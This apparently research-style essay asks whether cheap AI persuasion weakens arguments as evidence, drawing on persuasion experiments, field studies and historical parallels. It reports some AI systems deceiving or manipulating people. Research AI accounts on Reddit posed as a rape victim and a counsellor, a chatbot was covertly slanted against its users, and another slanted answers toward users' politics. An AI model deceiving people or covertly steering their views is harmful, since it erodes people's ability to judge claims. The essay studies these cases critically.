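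### Election candidates

The question of whom to vote for has no true answer, but an AI arguing for a candidate still makes factual claims. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which voters were randomly assigned to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, Canada and Poland, the AI moved people towards the candidate they had liked less. In the 2024 American election, this happened both to Kamala Harris's supporters when the AI argued for Donald Trump and to Trump's supporters when it argued for Harris. The paper also reports on AI arguing for and against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

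The AI arguing for Trump made more inaccurate claims. But according to the referees who reviewed an earlier version of the paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, accuracy did not correlate with persuasiveness. One referee objected that this evidence was only correlational, and that the researchers should have deliberately added or removed false claims. The later experiment came close to this by telling GPT-4o to be accurate, and accuracy did make a difference there when the conclusion was false.

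Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who point out that the errors were uneven even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Such an instruction can only work as well as the model's knowledge allows. If a model knows less about one side, its case for that side will contain more errors without anyone intending it. The AI also persuaded participants in the study although they knew it would try to.

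### How long the effects last

Most of the change wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants from the attitude experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's persuasive effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. The referees report that about a third of the effect in the election study remained after a month.

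Fading would favor true beliefs if false ones faded faster, but neither follow-up tested that. The policy positions in the first and the choice between candidates in the second had no known correct answers. If true and false beliefs fade at the same rate, waiting a few months weakens the influence of arguments without making the remaining influence more reliable.

### The likelihood ratio these results suggest

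The conspiracy experiments are the best guide to what happens when listeners know little about the subject. From the average changes they report, we can roughly estimate how often a chatbot moves a listener at least ten points towards its conclusion when that conclusion is true, and how often when it is false. The estimate assumes that individual changes form a bell curve whose width matches the published margins of error.

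| Model | Listeners who move at least 10 points towards a true conclusion | Listeners who move at least 10 points towards a false one | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 54% | 58% | 0.9 | 48% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 55% | 55% | 1.0 | 50% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | 52% | 40% | 1.3 | 57% |

The bell curve is only approximate. For changes of at least 40 points in the first experiment, it gives 12% and 6%, but the actual figures were 16% and 7%. The approximation would have to be much worse than that for the first two rows to be strong evidence. A ratio near 1 is about what the pessimists assumed, and the quiz's 1.8 doesn't contradict it, since the quiz takers could have done better without the argument.

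These figures assume that the listener hears one side and can't look anything up. The experiments on AI debate found that an opponent can improve a listener's judgment. The figures also assume that arguments for true and false conclusions are equally common, but outside a laboratory people choose which arguments to ask for. If they choose from equal numbers of true and false claims, and 70% of the arguments they request are for true ones, then just coming across an argument for a claim is evidence for it, with a ratio of 2.3. That evidence would come from the judgment of the people asking, so a reader would get it from a badly written argument too.

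Conspiracy theories may also be a poor stand-in for other false claims. They usually come with decades of suggestive detail that an AI can use to argue for them. Experts have also rebutted them at length, so the AI arguing for the truth had good material too. A false claim about the effects of a new tax would come with less of both, and it is hard to guess which side's arguments that would weaken more.

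### An experiment on questions nobody can look up

A better test would use questions that resemble ordinary policy disputes but have answers, such as whether a tutoring scheme raised test scores or a cash grant kept people in work, taken from field trials with unpublished results. Researchers could randomly assign an AI to argue that the scheme worked or that it didn't. The AI couldn't know the answer, so it would have to rely on existing evidence, as advocates do. Once the results came out, the researchers would compare how often the AI had convinced people when it argued for the right answer with how often it had when it argued for the wrong one.

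A study would need several hundred questions, because an AI might happen to have unusually good material on any one of them. Some participants should hear from an AI that is free to invent things, and others from one instructed to be accurate. Some should have ten minutes to search the web first. All should say whether they thought the AI was making things up, and rate the claim again some months later.

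A study would need only about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.3, if 52% of listeners accept true conclusions and 40% accept false ones. This assumes that the questions add little extra noise. Detecting a ratio of 1.06 would take about 4,350 people in each group, but a ratio that small hardly matters to a listener.

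## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life

People in persuasion experiments read what the AI writes because researchers recruited them to, often for pay. In ordinary life they can ignore it. A general loss of trust in arguments would be justified only if people often come across arguments that somebody asked an AI to write, and pay attention to them.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

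The most direct test so far is a field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). It randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

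Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The open conversation shows that people's views on this policy could change, so stubbornness doesn't explain why the hidden arguments had so little effect. The difference between the first two groups measures the effect of giving someone a slanted chatbot, whether or not they ever mention the policy to it. That is the relevant number for anyone who fears that a company will secretly slant its product on one issue.

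Kalla's result is less informative about the hidden arguments. If the policy came up for only one participant in eleven, and each of those people moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would be 0.033, almost exactly what Kalla found. If the policy came up for everyone, the hidden arguments were about a tenth as effective as the open conversation. The average alone fits both cases, but in the first, hidden arguments are as persuasive as the open conversation when the policy comes up.

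The estimate is also imprecise. With three equal groups and no adjustment for people's earlier answers, the margin of error would be about 0.085 either way. The hidden arguments may therefore have had no effect, or they may have shifted attitudes by as much as 0.12, only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

The comparison group also used a chatbot, so any influence that both versions had would cancel out, and the experiment can't show how ordinary chatbots affect people's opinions. The experiment also covered only one policy, on which participants already had a view, and people may be easier to sway on a subject they have never thought about.

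Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. But users can start one themselves by asking for the best case against a policy. The experiment does not show how often they do this.

### Getting people to listen

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Karthik Tadepalli makes the same point in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) about canvassers, who have to get people to listen before they can persuade them. Volunteers in an experiment have already agreed to listen, and Tadepalli suspects that they also hold their beliefs less firmly than most people.

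In three attempts to engage people in political conversations with AI outside the lab, few responded. Yale researchers ran Facebook ads offering people $1 to discuss politics with an AI. The ads reached 8,000 people, and 73, or 0.9%, exchanged at least two rounds of messages, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*. In a Wisconsin court race, a group called Defend Our Courts had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million people the group had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 replied, which is also about 0.9%. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters answered, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

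People who sell these systems give higher figures. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia of the firm Vector Political says that 5% to 10% of recipients respond, and that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. He also says the firm sent 2.5 million texts this year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If each text went to a different person, only about 1% of recipients had a conversation, so he may be counting just the longer exchanges as conversations.

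If 1% of the people contacted reply, and the conversation moves each of them by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average across everyone contacted moves by a tenth of a point. That could still matter in a very close race. If one in ten of the people who replied in Wisconsin had changed their vote, about 1,000 votes would have changed.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Language models have made the writing almost free, but the savings are limited because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

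CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaign chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, but only sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, uses one. He calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that his campaign was listening. A chatbot could achieve that for a campaign like his without changing anyone's mind.

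Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, ranks AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rank, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to accomplish in the world. The ranking also covers a much wider set of abilities than a short chat about housing policy tests, including building relationships and inventing ideologies. AI could therefore rank below professionals overall and still be better than them at plain argument.

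### What the midterms can't settle

Tadepalli finds the 2026 election results the most compelling evidence. He says campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans. He reasons that if the ads had changed minds, voters should have swung late to the Republicans, and the polls should have partly missed it. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

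A polling error is weak evidence of what the ads did. An ad that changed someone's mind in September would already have affected the October polls, so ads could make the polls wrong only by persuading people after the last interviews. Pollsters also miss by several points for reasons unrelated to ads, such as a bad guess about who will vote.

Suppose that polling errors in such races have a standard deviation of 4 points. Pollsters tend to miss in the same direction everywhere, so all the races count as one observation. If the Democrats did four points better than the polls predicted, that result is 7.6 times as likely if the ads did nothing as if they gave the Republicans five late points, which is decent evidence against a huge effect. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the ads did nothing as if they gave the Republicans one late point, so it is hardly evidence against a small effect.

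The Republicans' defeat is no better as evidence, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. An AI-generated ad is also a fixed message, whereas the most striking laboratory results come from conversations. Simon reports that in the large British experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single messages.

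Democrats used AI too, for instance in Parsi's texts. If both sides persuaded equally well, the effects would cancel out in the vote count, though thousands of people would have changed their minds because of arguments written to support a chosen side. The net effect decides an election, but how much those people should trust the arguments depends on how the arguments were produced, which the vote count can't show.

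### Failures on record and a success that stayed hidden

Foreign influence operations have money and few scruples, but they have mostly failed to find an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

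These failures show that making text easy to produce doesn't bring it readers. But that first report describes the models of 2024, and a company can only report the operations it catches. Tadepalli also asks whether his readers have ever seen a bot change anyone's mind online. They could miss successful cases too, since a bot that persuaded people would probably look like a person.

An experiment on Reddit suggests how much AI persuasion could go unnoticed. On the forum Change My View, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts there, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, tailored to the gender, age, ethnicity and politics that the AI inferred from each person's posting history. The researchers told the moderators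 only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum's users in late April.

Linch reports that the accounts changed people's minds at the 98th percentile of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors who rated arguments of this kind placed GPT-4o, the model the accounts used, at about the 78th percentile. The model therefore seems to have ranked higher in the field, though OpenAI's test measured the quality of arguments rather than changed minds. The field ranking also compares the accounts with people who chose which posts to answer. Most users of such a forum probably change few minds, so an account could rank near the top and still fail to persuade most of the time.

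The AI accounts also lied about who they were, with false identities including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch learned more from this than from the ranking, because anyone using AI to manipulate people would presumably lie too. A personal story works as testimony, and the reader of an anonymous comment has almost no way to check it.

The experiment was a serious breach of research ethics, because the people in it had not agreed to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The abstract of the team's paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to spread deceptive content on an unprecedented scale, and the team itself did roughly this on a small scale.

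Everyone who posts on Change My View has asked for counterarguments and is ready to read them, which supports the sceptics' doubt that persuasion there would carry over to ordinary life. But it also shows that sceptics should expect AI persuasion to work wherever people go looking for arguments.

### Reasons in everyday answers

People also go to chatbots for answers, so AI can reach them without a canvasser at the door. In a Pew Research Center survey, 8% of American adults said they had used AI for election information, compared with 40% in a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports both figures and attributes the gap to how the questions were asked. Also, 65% of Americans say they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results.

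In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how often chatbots use persuasive techniques without being told to. They turned 40 Reddit posts on politics, marketing, mental health and general questions into opening questions, and had AI play the user in conversations with five language models. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the techniques in every reply, including its own. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the AI replies and 22.6% of the human comments, while people relied on negative emotions and personal testimony more often than the AI did.

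The near-100% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the audit counted giving a reason as a persuasion technique. Almost any decent explanation qualifies, and a long reply has more chances to include a reason than a short comment. The users were simulated, so the audit couldn't measure changes in real people's beliefs. Still, it suggests that someone who asks a chatbot for advice will nearly always get reasons along with it.

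A chatbot answering an open question need not produce those reasons to support a conclusion chosen in advance, because it can select the conclusion it has most evidence for. But something other than the evidence may affect its choice, possibly including the user's own politics. In the last days before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of them switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which is a tiny shift, and the analysis is preliminary. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant came from what the answers emphasised. Kalla's slanted chatbot argued against its users, so we can learn little from his experiment about a slant that agrees with them, which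 people are less likely to notice or resist.

Campaigns can also influence chatbots' answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a test in which chatbots kept citing the website of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, because its pages on the issues were detailed and clearly labelled. A voter who asks a neutral question may then get a campaign's argument in the chatbot's words. The campaign doesn't have to get the voter's attention first, because the voter asked the question.

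### The arguments people heed

Low attention limits how many people AI can mislead, but it doesn't make a convincing argument better evidence for the people it does convince. Let *a* be the share of people who pay attention to an argument, and let *t* and *f* be the shares of those people it convinces when its conclusion is true and when it is false. If attention doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true, the likelihood ratio of being convinced is:

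(a × t) / (a × f) = t / f

How many people listen to an argument doesn't change how much being convinced by it is worth as evidence. If an AI convinces 55% of attentive listeners whichever side it takes, being convinced is worthless as evidence, whether everyone listens or only one person in a hundred does. A field experiment could therefore find an average effect close to zero even though the few people who changed their minds had no good reason to.

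Attention does matter for someone who hears many kinds of arguments and can't tell which ones an AI wrote on request. In a hypothetical case, half of the convincing arguments available to a reader were written by AI on request. Of those, 51% have true conclusions (the earlier ratio of 1.06), as do 75% of the others (a ratio of 3). The reader pays attention to one in five of the others.

| Share of made-to-order arguments the reader heeds | Made-to-order share of all the arguments the reader heeds | Chance that a heeded argument has a true conclusion |
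|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 73% |
| 20% | 50% | 63% |
| 60% | 75% | 57% |

The first row describes someone who deletes campaign texts and scrolls past bots. This person encounters as many made-to-order arguments as anyone else in the table but can still trust convincing arguments almost as much as before. The last row describes someone who regularly asks a chatbot for the best case for a view and reads the result carefully.

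To find out which row a reader is in, researchers would have to record which arguments people read and believe, then trace who chose the conclusions. Measuring how much online text AI has written wouldn't show this. An AI-written product description may not argue for anything, and someone who has a chatbot tidy up their own essay still chose the conclusion. A lobbyist's leaflet is written to support a conclusion chosen in advance, even if a person wrote every word, so replacing its author with a chatbot changes little about how far to trust it.

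## How earlier societies dealt with argument for hire

People in ancient Athens could already pay to have either side of a question argued well, and some of them feared what this would do to the city, but argument survived. Optimists about AI can take that as a sign that courts and other institutions adapt to cheaper persuasion, while pessimists can reply that persuasion has never been nearly this cheap. Examining how earlier societies responded, and whether the same responses would work on AI, helps in deciding between these views.

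### Lessons in arguing both sides

Athenians spoke for themselves in court, before juries of several hundred, so anyone with property or enemies could benefit from speaking persuasively. Travelling teachers called sophists taught this skill for a fee. Most of their writing is lost, and much of what people believe about them comes from Plato, their opponent.

The *Dissoi Logoi*, or "double arguments", is much like the two essays on the health insurance law. Its anonymous author, probably writing around 400 BC, first argues that good and bad are the same thing, and says that he agrees. Death, for example, is bad for the dead but good for undertakers, and worn-out shoes are good for the cobbler. Then he argues that good and bad are different, and says that he agrees with that too. If they were the same, he says, anyone who had done his parents great good would also have done them great harm.

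The two cases in the *Dissoi Logoi* conflict less than they seem to. The examples of the undertaker and the cobbler show that one event can be good for one person and bad for another. The second case is an argument against the much stronger claim that good and bad are identical. A student who notices the difference has learned something found in neither case, which is a fair defence of teaching both.

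The sophist Gorgias made larger claims for persuasion in his *Encomium of Helen*, a speech defending the woman whom Greeks blamed for the Trojan War. He argued that speech acts on the soul as drugs act on the body, so if someone talked Helen into going to Troy, she was unlucky rather than guilty. That reasoning would excuse anyone who acted on bad advice, but his explanation of why speech is so powerful holds up well. People can't remember all of the past or foresee the future, so on most subjects they rely on opinion, which is easy to change. Recent experiments fit this explanation, since AI had more trouble persuading people of wrong answers when they already knew something about the question.

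Aristophanes' comedy *Clouds*, from 423 BC, showed what frightened people about argument for hire. Strepsiades is deep in debt because of his son's racehorses. He hears that Socrates teaches a Worse Argument that can win unjust cases, and sends his son to learn it so that the family won't have to pay. The son comes home, beats his father, and argues that he was right to do so because Strepsiades used to beat him out of care. Strepsiades is convinced, and turns against clever arguments only when his son offers to prove that he may beat his mother as well. He then burns down the school.

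In Aristophanes' comedy *Clouds*, Strepsiades has no objection to the Worse Argument while it helps him against his creditors, much as some people now dismiss AI arguments only when they dislike the conclusion. Distrust of clever argument can also hurt people who argue honestly. Strepsiades burns down Socrates' school, which may have been the wrong target, since Plato insisted that Socrates took no fees. In Plato's version of the trial of 399 BC, which ended in a death sentence, Socrates says that the comedy helped to turn people against him.

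### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that an orator could beat a doctor in a contest for the post of city physician. Socrates gets him to concede that this would work only on people who know no medicine, so an ignorant speaker would be more convincing than an expert to an ignorant audience. Socrates also says that a speaker can't quickly teach a large jury about right and wrong, so juries leave with beliefs rather than knowledge. When a city needs a doctor or a shipbuilder, he says, it should take advice from people who have the skill, which is an early argument for trusting sources because of their expertise.

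Plato criticised rhetoric, but he lets Gorgias argue well that somebody has to persuade people to act on what experts know. Gorgias says he often visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to accept medicine or surgery when his brother couldn't. He adds that Athens built its harbour and walls on the advice of politicians such as Themistocles, not of builders.

Plato returned to the subject in the *Phaedrus*, where Socrates describes the advice of a rhetoric teacher called Tisias. If a small, brave man robs a big coward and the case comes to court, Tisias advises both men to tell a plausible story instead of the truth. The coward should deny that the robber was alone, and the robber should ask how a little man like him could have attacked someone so large.

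Socrates also complains that a written text gives the same answer to every question. A chatbot doesn't have this defect, but its fluent answers wouldn't have convinced him that it understood the subject. Yet he rebukes Phaedrus for caring who said something instead of whether it is true, so people who think arguments should be judged by their content can quote the same dialogue.

Plato's student Aristotle defended rhetoric. He thought people should learn to argue both sides so that they can see how things really stand and answer an opponent who argues unfairly. He blamed sophistry on the speaker's purpose rather than on the skill. He also held that true claims are naturally easier to prove and more convincing, so when the wrong side wins, the right side's advocates are at fault.

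Aristotle in effect thought a convincing argument had a likelihood ratio above 1. The quiz experiment supports this view, with a ratio of 1.8 even for an AI, but the conspiracy experiments gave a ratio of about 1. Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that rhetoric deals with matters that more or less everyone knows something about. He may still be right about those matters, but much of modern politics falls outside them.

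### Carneades in Rome

In 155 BC, Athens sent three philosophers to Rome to get a fine reduced. One of them, Carneades, headed Plato's old school, which had become sceptical. Later writers report that he praised justice one day and argued against it the next. He supposedly told the Romans that if they wanted to be just, they would have to give back everything they had conquered and live in huts again. The Christian writer Lactantius, who tells the story, explains that Carneades had nothing against justice and only wanted to show that its defenders had no solid arguments, which would make the second speech an undercutting defeater.

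Pliny the Elder reports that the senator Cato wanted the envoys to leave quickly because it was hard to tell what was true when Carneades argued. People now have the same worry about chatbots. Cato's remedy of removing the arguer didn't work for long. Within eighty years Cicero was studying in Greece, and he later recommended arguing both sides as training for an orator.

Carneades may never have given the two speeches. Lactantius wrote more than four centuries after the embassy and relied on a dialogue that Cicero wrote about a century after it, in which a character presents the case against justice. Plutarch's account of the embassy doesn't mention the speeches, and some modern scholars suspect that Cicero invented them. So the story is better evidence of what later Romans found alarming than of what Carneades did.

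According to Sextus Empiricus, a later sceptic, Carneades still thought people could act on what seemed convincing if they tested it as carefully as the stakes required. A man who sees a coil of rope in a dark room may take it for a snake and jump over it, but if he has time he should go back and prod it with a stick. People question one witness about a small matter and several about a larger one, and when a great deal is at stake they check each witness against the others. This remains good advice, though readers can test only the claims they have the means to check.

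### The counterargument nobody has found

Sextus, a doctor who probably lived in the second or third century AD, based a way of life on opposing arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), his kind of sceptic can find, for any argument, an equally convincing one with a conflicting conclusion. The sceptic then suspends judgment, and tranquillity follows by luck. Sextus compares this to the painter Apelles, who couldn't get the foam on a horse's mouth right, threw his sponge at the picture, and produced the foam. Whoever attached the *Dissoi Logoi* to Sextus's works presumably saw it as an early example of the method. Anyone with a chatbot now has most of the sceptic's skill at finding opposing arguments.

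Sextus offers the best ancient support for the view that argument strength stops being evidence. He says he studies natural science in order to oppose an equal account to every account, and scholars have asked whether someone with that aim is still looking for the truth. Machuca (2017), in *Again on Sextus on Persuasiveness and Equipollence*, and Svavar Svavarsson debate whether the sceptic has to find both arguments equally persuasive himself. Sextus's method is flawed because, if the sceptic can always produce a balance, producing one is no reason to suspend judgment, and listeners should keep whatever confidence they had before.

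When the sceptic can't find an equally strong argument against the one he has just heard, Sextus says he still shouldn't agree yet. Sextus reasons that every school's favourite argument was sound before anyone knew of it, so a sound counterargument may likewise exist that nobody has found.

The possibility is real, but how much it matters depends on how hard people have looked for a fault and whether they could have recognised one. Finding no fault in the bridge report gave the engineer strong evidence that it was sound, because an engineer would have noticed one, but it gave the shopkeeper almost none. Sextus's reply is therefore a good reason to wait before accepting a case that a chatbot wrote this morning. It gives us little reason to doubt Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which mathematicians have checked for over two thousand years.

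The reply also applies to itself, since someone might one day find a good objection to it. Machuca notes in *The Pyrrhonian Argument from Possible Disagreement* that it seems to make the search for truth hopeless, though sceptics claim to be continuing that search. According to *The Ancient Sceptic Attitude and Disagreement*, Sextus meant only that the arguments had balanced up to now. That claim is more modest, but a sceptic who can always appeal to undiscovered arguments never has to admit that the balance has changed.

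In *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi offers a better version, based on history instead of mere possibility. Past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to their own theories, so present ones probably do too. This is a strong reason for doubt in philosophy and a weaker one in fields where arguments have usually survived.

One standard objection to scepticism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism*, is that sceptics could not manage daily life, since everyday choices seem to require judgments. Sextus answered that they could follow appearances, feelings, the skills of a trade, and local laws and customs. A sceptic in a city with bad customs would therefore have kept them, and epistemic learned helplessness has the same problem.

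### What courts did about hired advocates

A court can't suspend judgment, because it has to either free the prisoner or not. When the arguments balance, the side with the burden of proof loses. A claimant loses if the judge thinks the claim is exactly 50% likely to be true, and a prosecutor has to establish a much higher probability.

Athens discouraged unsupported claims by making some accusers risk money. In some cases the accuser had to pay a deposit, which he forfeited if he lost. A prosecutor on a public charge who won less than a fifth of the votes usually owed 1,000 drachmas. Aristotle also approved of courts that stopped speakers from wandering off the point.

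Until 1836, English law barred barristers from addressing the jury on behalf of people accused of most felonies. One defence of the rule was that an honest person needs no skill to tell the truth, which is roughly what Aristotle believed. Parliament ended the rule after deciding that the accused needed help.

An opponent mainly protects the jury against selective use of evidence. In the earlier example, each of the ten studies had a 60% chance of supporting a true claim and a 40% chance of supporting a false one. If seven came out in favour, an advocate who quotes three of those should raise a careful listener's confidence in the claim only from 50% to 54%. If the opponent then produces the three unfavourable studies and the advocate answers with the remaining four, the jury sees all ten. Together, they have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5, which justifies 84% confidence.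 If only four studies had been favourable, a full hearing would have lowered the jury's confidence to 31%.

Courts also have rules for problems that an opposing lawyer can't fix. They usually exclude hearsay, partly because nobody can cross-examine a speaker who isn't there. Witnesses who lie can go to prison. In most American states, professional rules require lawyers to tell the court about binding precedent against their own client if the other side has missed it. American judges also routinely tell jurors that what the lawyers say is not evidence. In effect, they are telling jurors to weigh the testimony and documents a lawyer points to, but not the lawyer's eloquence.

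These rules worked well in an early case of AI argument. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The opposing lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The false claims were easy to check, an opponent had a reason to check them, and named people had signed the brief.

Courts are the main model for AI debate and for AI critics generally, but a critic provides only one part of a court, the opposing advocate. Someone reading a political essay at home has no rules of evidence or witnesses under oath. Even in court, a rich client can hire a better lawyer, and the procedure costs so much that most disputes never get a hearing.

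### Teaching people to suspect propaganda

Twentieth-century persuaders could reach millions of people outside the courtroom. Edward Bernays, an American public relations adviser, described their methods in *Propaganda* (1928), which McKenna calls "admirably frank". Bernays wrote that an old-fashioned salesman who wanted to sell more bacon would tell people to eat it. A modern one would get doctors to say publicly that it was wholesome, because he knew that many people would follow their doctors' advice.

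This is a warning for anyone who wants to move trust from arguments to sources, since Bernays went straight for the sources. (How well his campaigns worked is hard to say, because much of the evidence comes from Bernays, who was also selling his services.)

In 1937 a group of American educators and social scientists founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis to help the public resist propaganda. It taught schools and discussion groups to spot seven devices, including name-calling, testimonials from admired people, and "card stacking", or selecting facts to favour one side. In 1939 it published a book that marked up speeches by the radio priest Charles Coughlin with a small symbol wherever he used one of these devices.

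Critics worried that the lessons would make students cynical about everything. They had reason to worry, because honest speakers use the same devices. If 80% of speeches for false claims and 70% of speeches for true claims contain at least one device, a listener who starts out 50% confident in a claim should drop only to 47% after spotting one. A student who rejects every speech that contains a device would reject most of the true claims. Card stacking is the most serious of the seven devices, but a listener can't detect it without knowing which facts the speaker left out.

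The institute closed in 1942, soon after the United States entered the war. Its directors thought that during a national emergency, people would misunderstand even-handed analysis of propaganda that included their own side's. A defence that depends on public goodwill may therefore disappear when governments are trying hardest to persuade people.

### Doubt as a product

The tobacco industry found that it could profit from doubt, which an executive at one company called "our product" in a 1969 memo. By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the main American cigarette companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused the disease and promising to pay for research. They then funded real scientists for decades, often to study other possible causes of disease.

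The tobacco companies only needed the safety of cigarettes to look like an open question, not to convince smokers of it. A dispute among scientists is normally a reason to doubt a claim. But if an industry pays for a dispute whenever a claim threatens its sales, the dispute isn't evidence for or against the claim. Readers who don't know about the payments will still lose confidence in the claim, just as they would gain confidence from a magazine endorsement they didn't know was paid for.

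Such a campaign works best on listeners who give up on arguments because experts can be found for every side. That counts against the pessimists' policy, because many smokers who followed it would have kept their existing beliefs.

Opinion shifted partly because of evidence that rhetoric couldn't alter. In 1951 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked doctors about their smoking and got usable answers from some 40,000. Then they waited and counted the deaths, much as the chemical physicians had proposed to count funerals three centuries earlier. This study is the best historical support for replacing persuasion with tests.

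Societies also relied on trusted sources, such as the committee on smoking that the US Surgeon General appointed, which reported in 1964. The tobacco industry could object to any candidate before the appointments were made, so it was hard to call the panel biased when it found that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1967 American regulators ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give time to messages against smoking. Cigarette consumption per person then fell for several years. When a ban on broadcast cigarette advertisements took effect in 1971, most of the opposing messages disappeared too, and consumption rose a little. Other things were changing at the same time, but the episode gives some support to the idea of pairing every advocate with a critic.

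Legal liability came last, when lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents and a federal judge ruled in 2006 that they had deceived the public for decades. Institutions eventually countered the campaign, but it took about fifty years, and a great many smokers died in the meantime.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

| | Cost to the person who wants an argument | Time to produce a case | Sides one supplier serves | Answers the listener's questions | Who pays for a falsehood |
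|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophists | High | Months of lessons | Any, one pupil at a time | Sometimes | The pupil who speaks |
| Trial lawyers | High | Weeks or more | One in each case | Rarely | Witnesses, and lawyers who mislead the court |
| Public relations | High in total, low per listener | Weeks | Usually one in each dispute | No | Seldom anyone |
| Tobacco's paid doubt | Very high | Years | One | No | The companies, decades later |
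| AI chatbots | Almost nothing | Seconds | All of them at once | Yes | Often unclear |

Hiring a skilled advocate used to cost far more than having AI write an argument does now. In *Clouds*, Socrates mentions a politician who paid one talent for lessons in speaking. Aristophanes was joking, but a talent was about 12,000 days of jury pay at the usual rate. High prices limited how many bad causes got a good advocate, and the old institutions always had that limit. A court that can catch one invented precedent might not keep up if every litigant could file a thousand pages a day.

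Before chatbots, a persuader also had to choose between reaching millions and answering each person's questions. A radio speaker couldn't reply to each listener, but opponents could hear the speech and publish an answer. They can't hear a private conversation with a chatbot, so they can't answer it, and the Institute for Propaganda Analysis could not have annotated it.

Liability is also harder to establish when AI writes the arguments. The case against the tobacco companies relied on memos that many employees had written over many years, whereas one person with a chatbot can run a campaign without colleagues who might leak anything. Suing the AI company would be an odd remedy for a misleading essay that contains only true statements, particularly if the same system would have written a rebuttal for anyone who asked.

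Opposing arguments are easier to get now than they were in the past. Opponents of the tobacco companies needed a regulator's help to get their messages on the air, whereas a reader today can get an answer to almost any argument within a minute. But nobody can make voters hear both sides before they decide, as a judge can with jurors.

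## What cheap persuasion does to democratic deliberation

According to the theory of deliberative democracy, political decisions are legitimate when they come out of free public reasoning among equals. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who did more than anyone to develop this view, wanted only the "unforced force of the better argument" to move people in a discussion. If AI can make either side's argument look better, people could freely agree on the wrong conclusion.

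### What Habermas asks of speakers

In Habermas's theory, someone who makes a serious assertion implicitly claims that it is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they mean it. Listeners can challenge any of these claims. "Discourse" is his term for the discussion that follows a challenge, in which people give reasons in the hope that everyone will come to agree.

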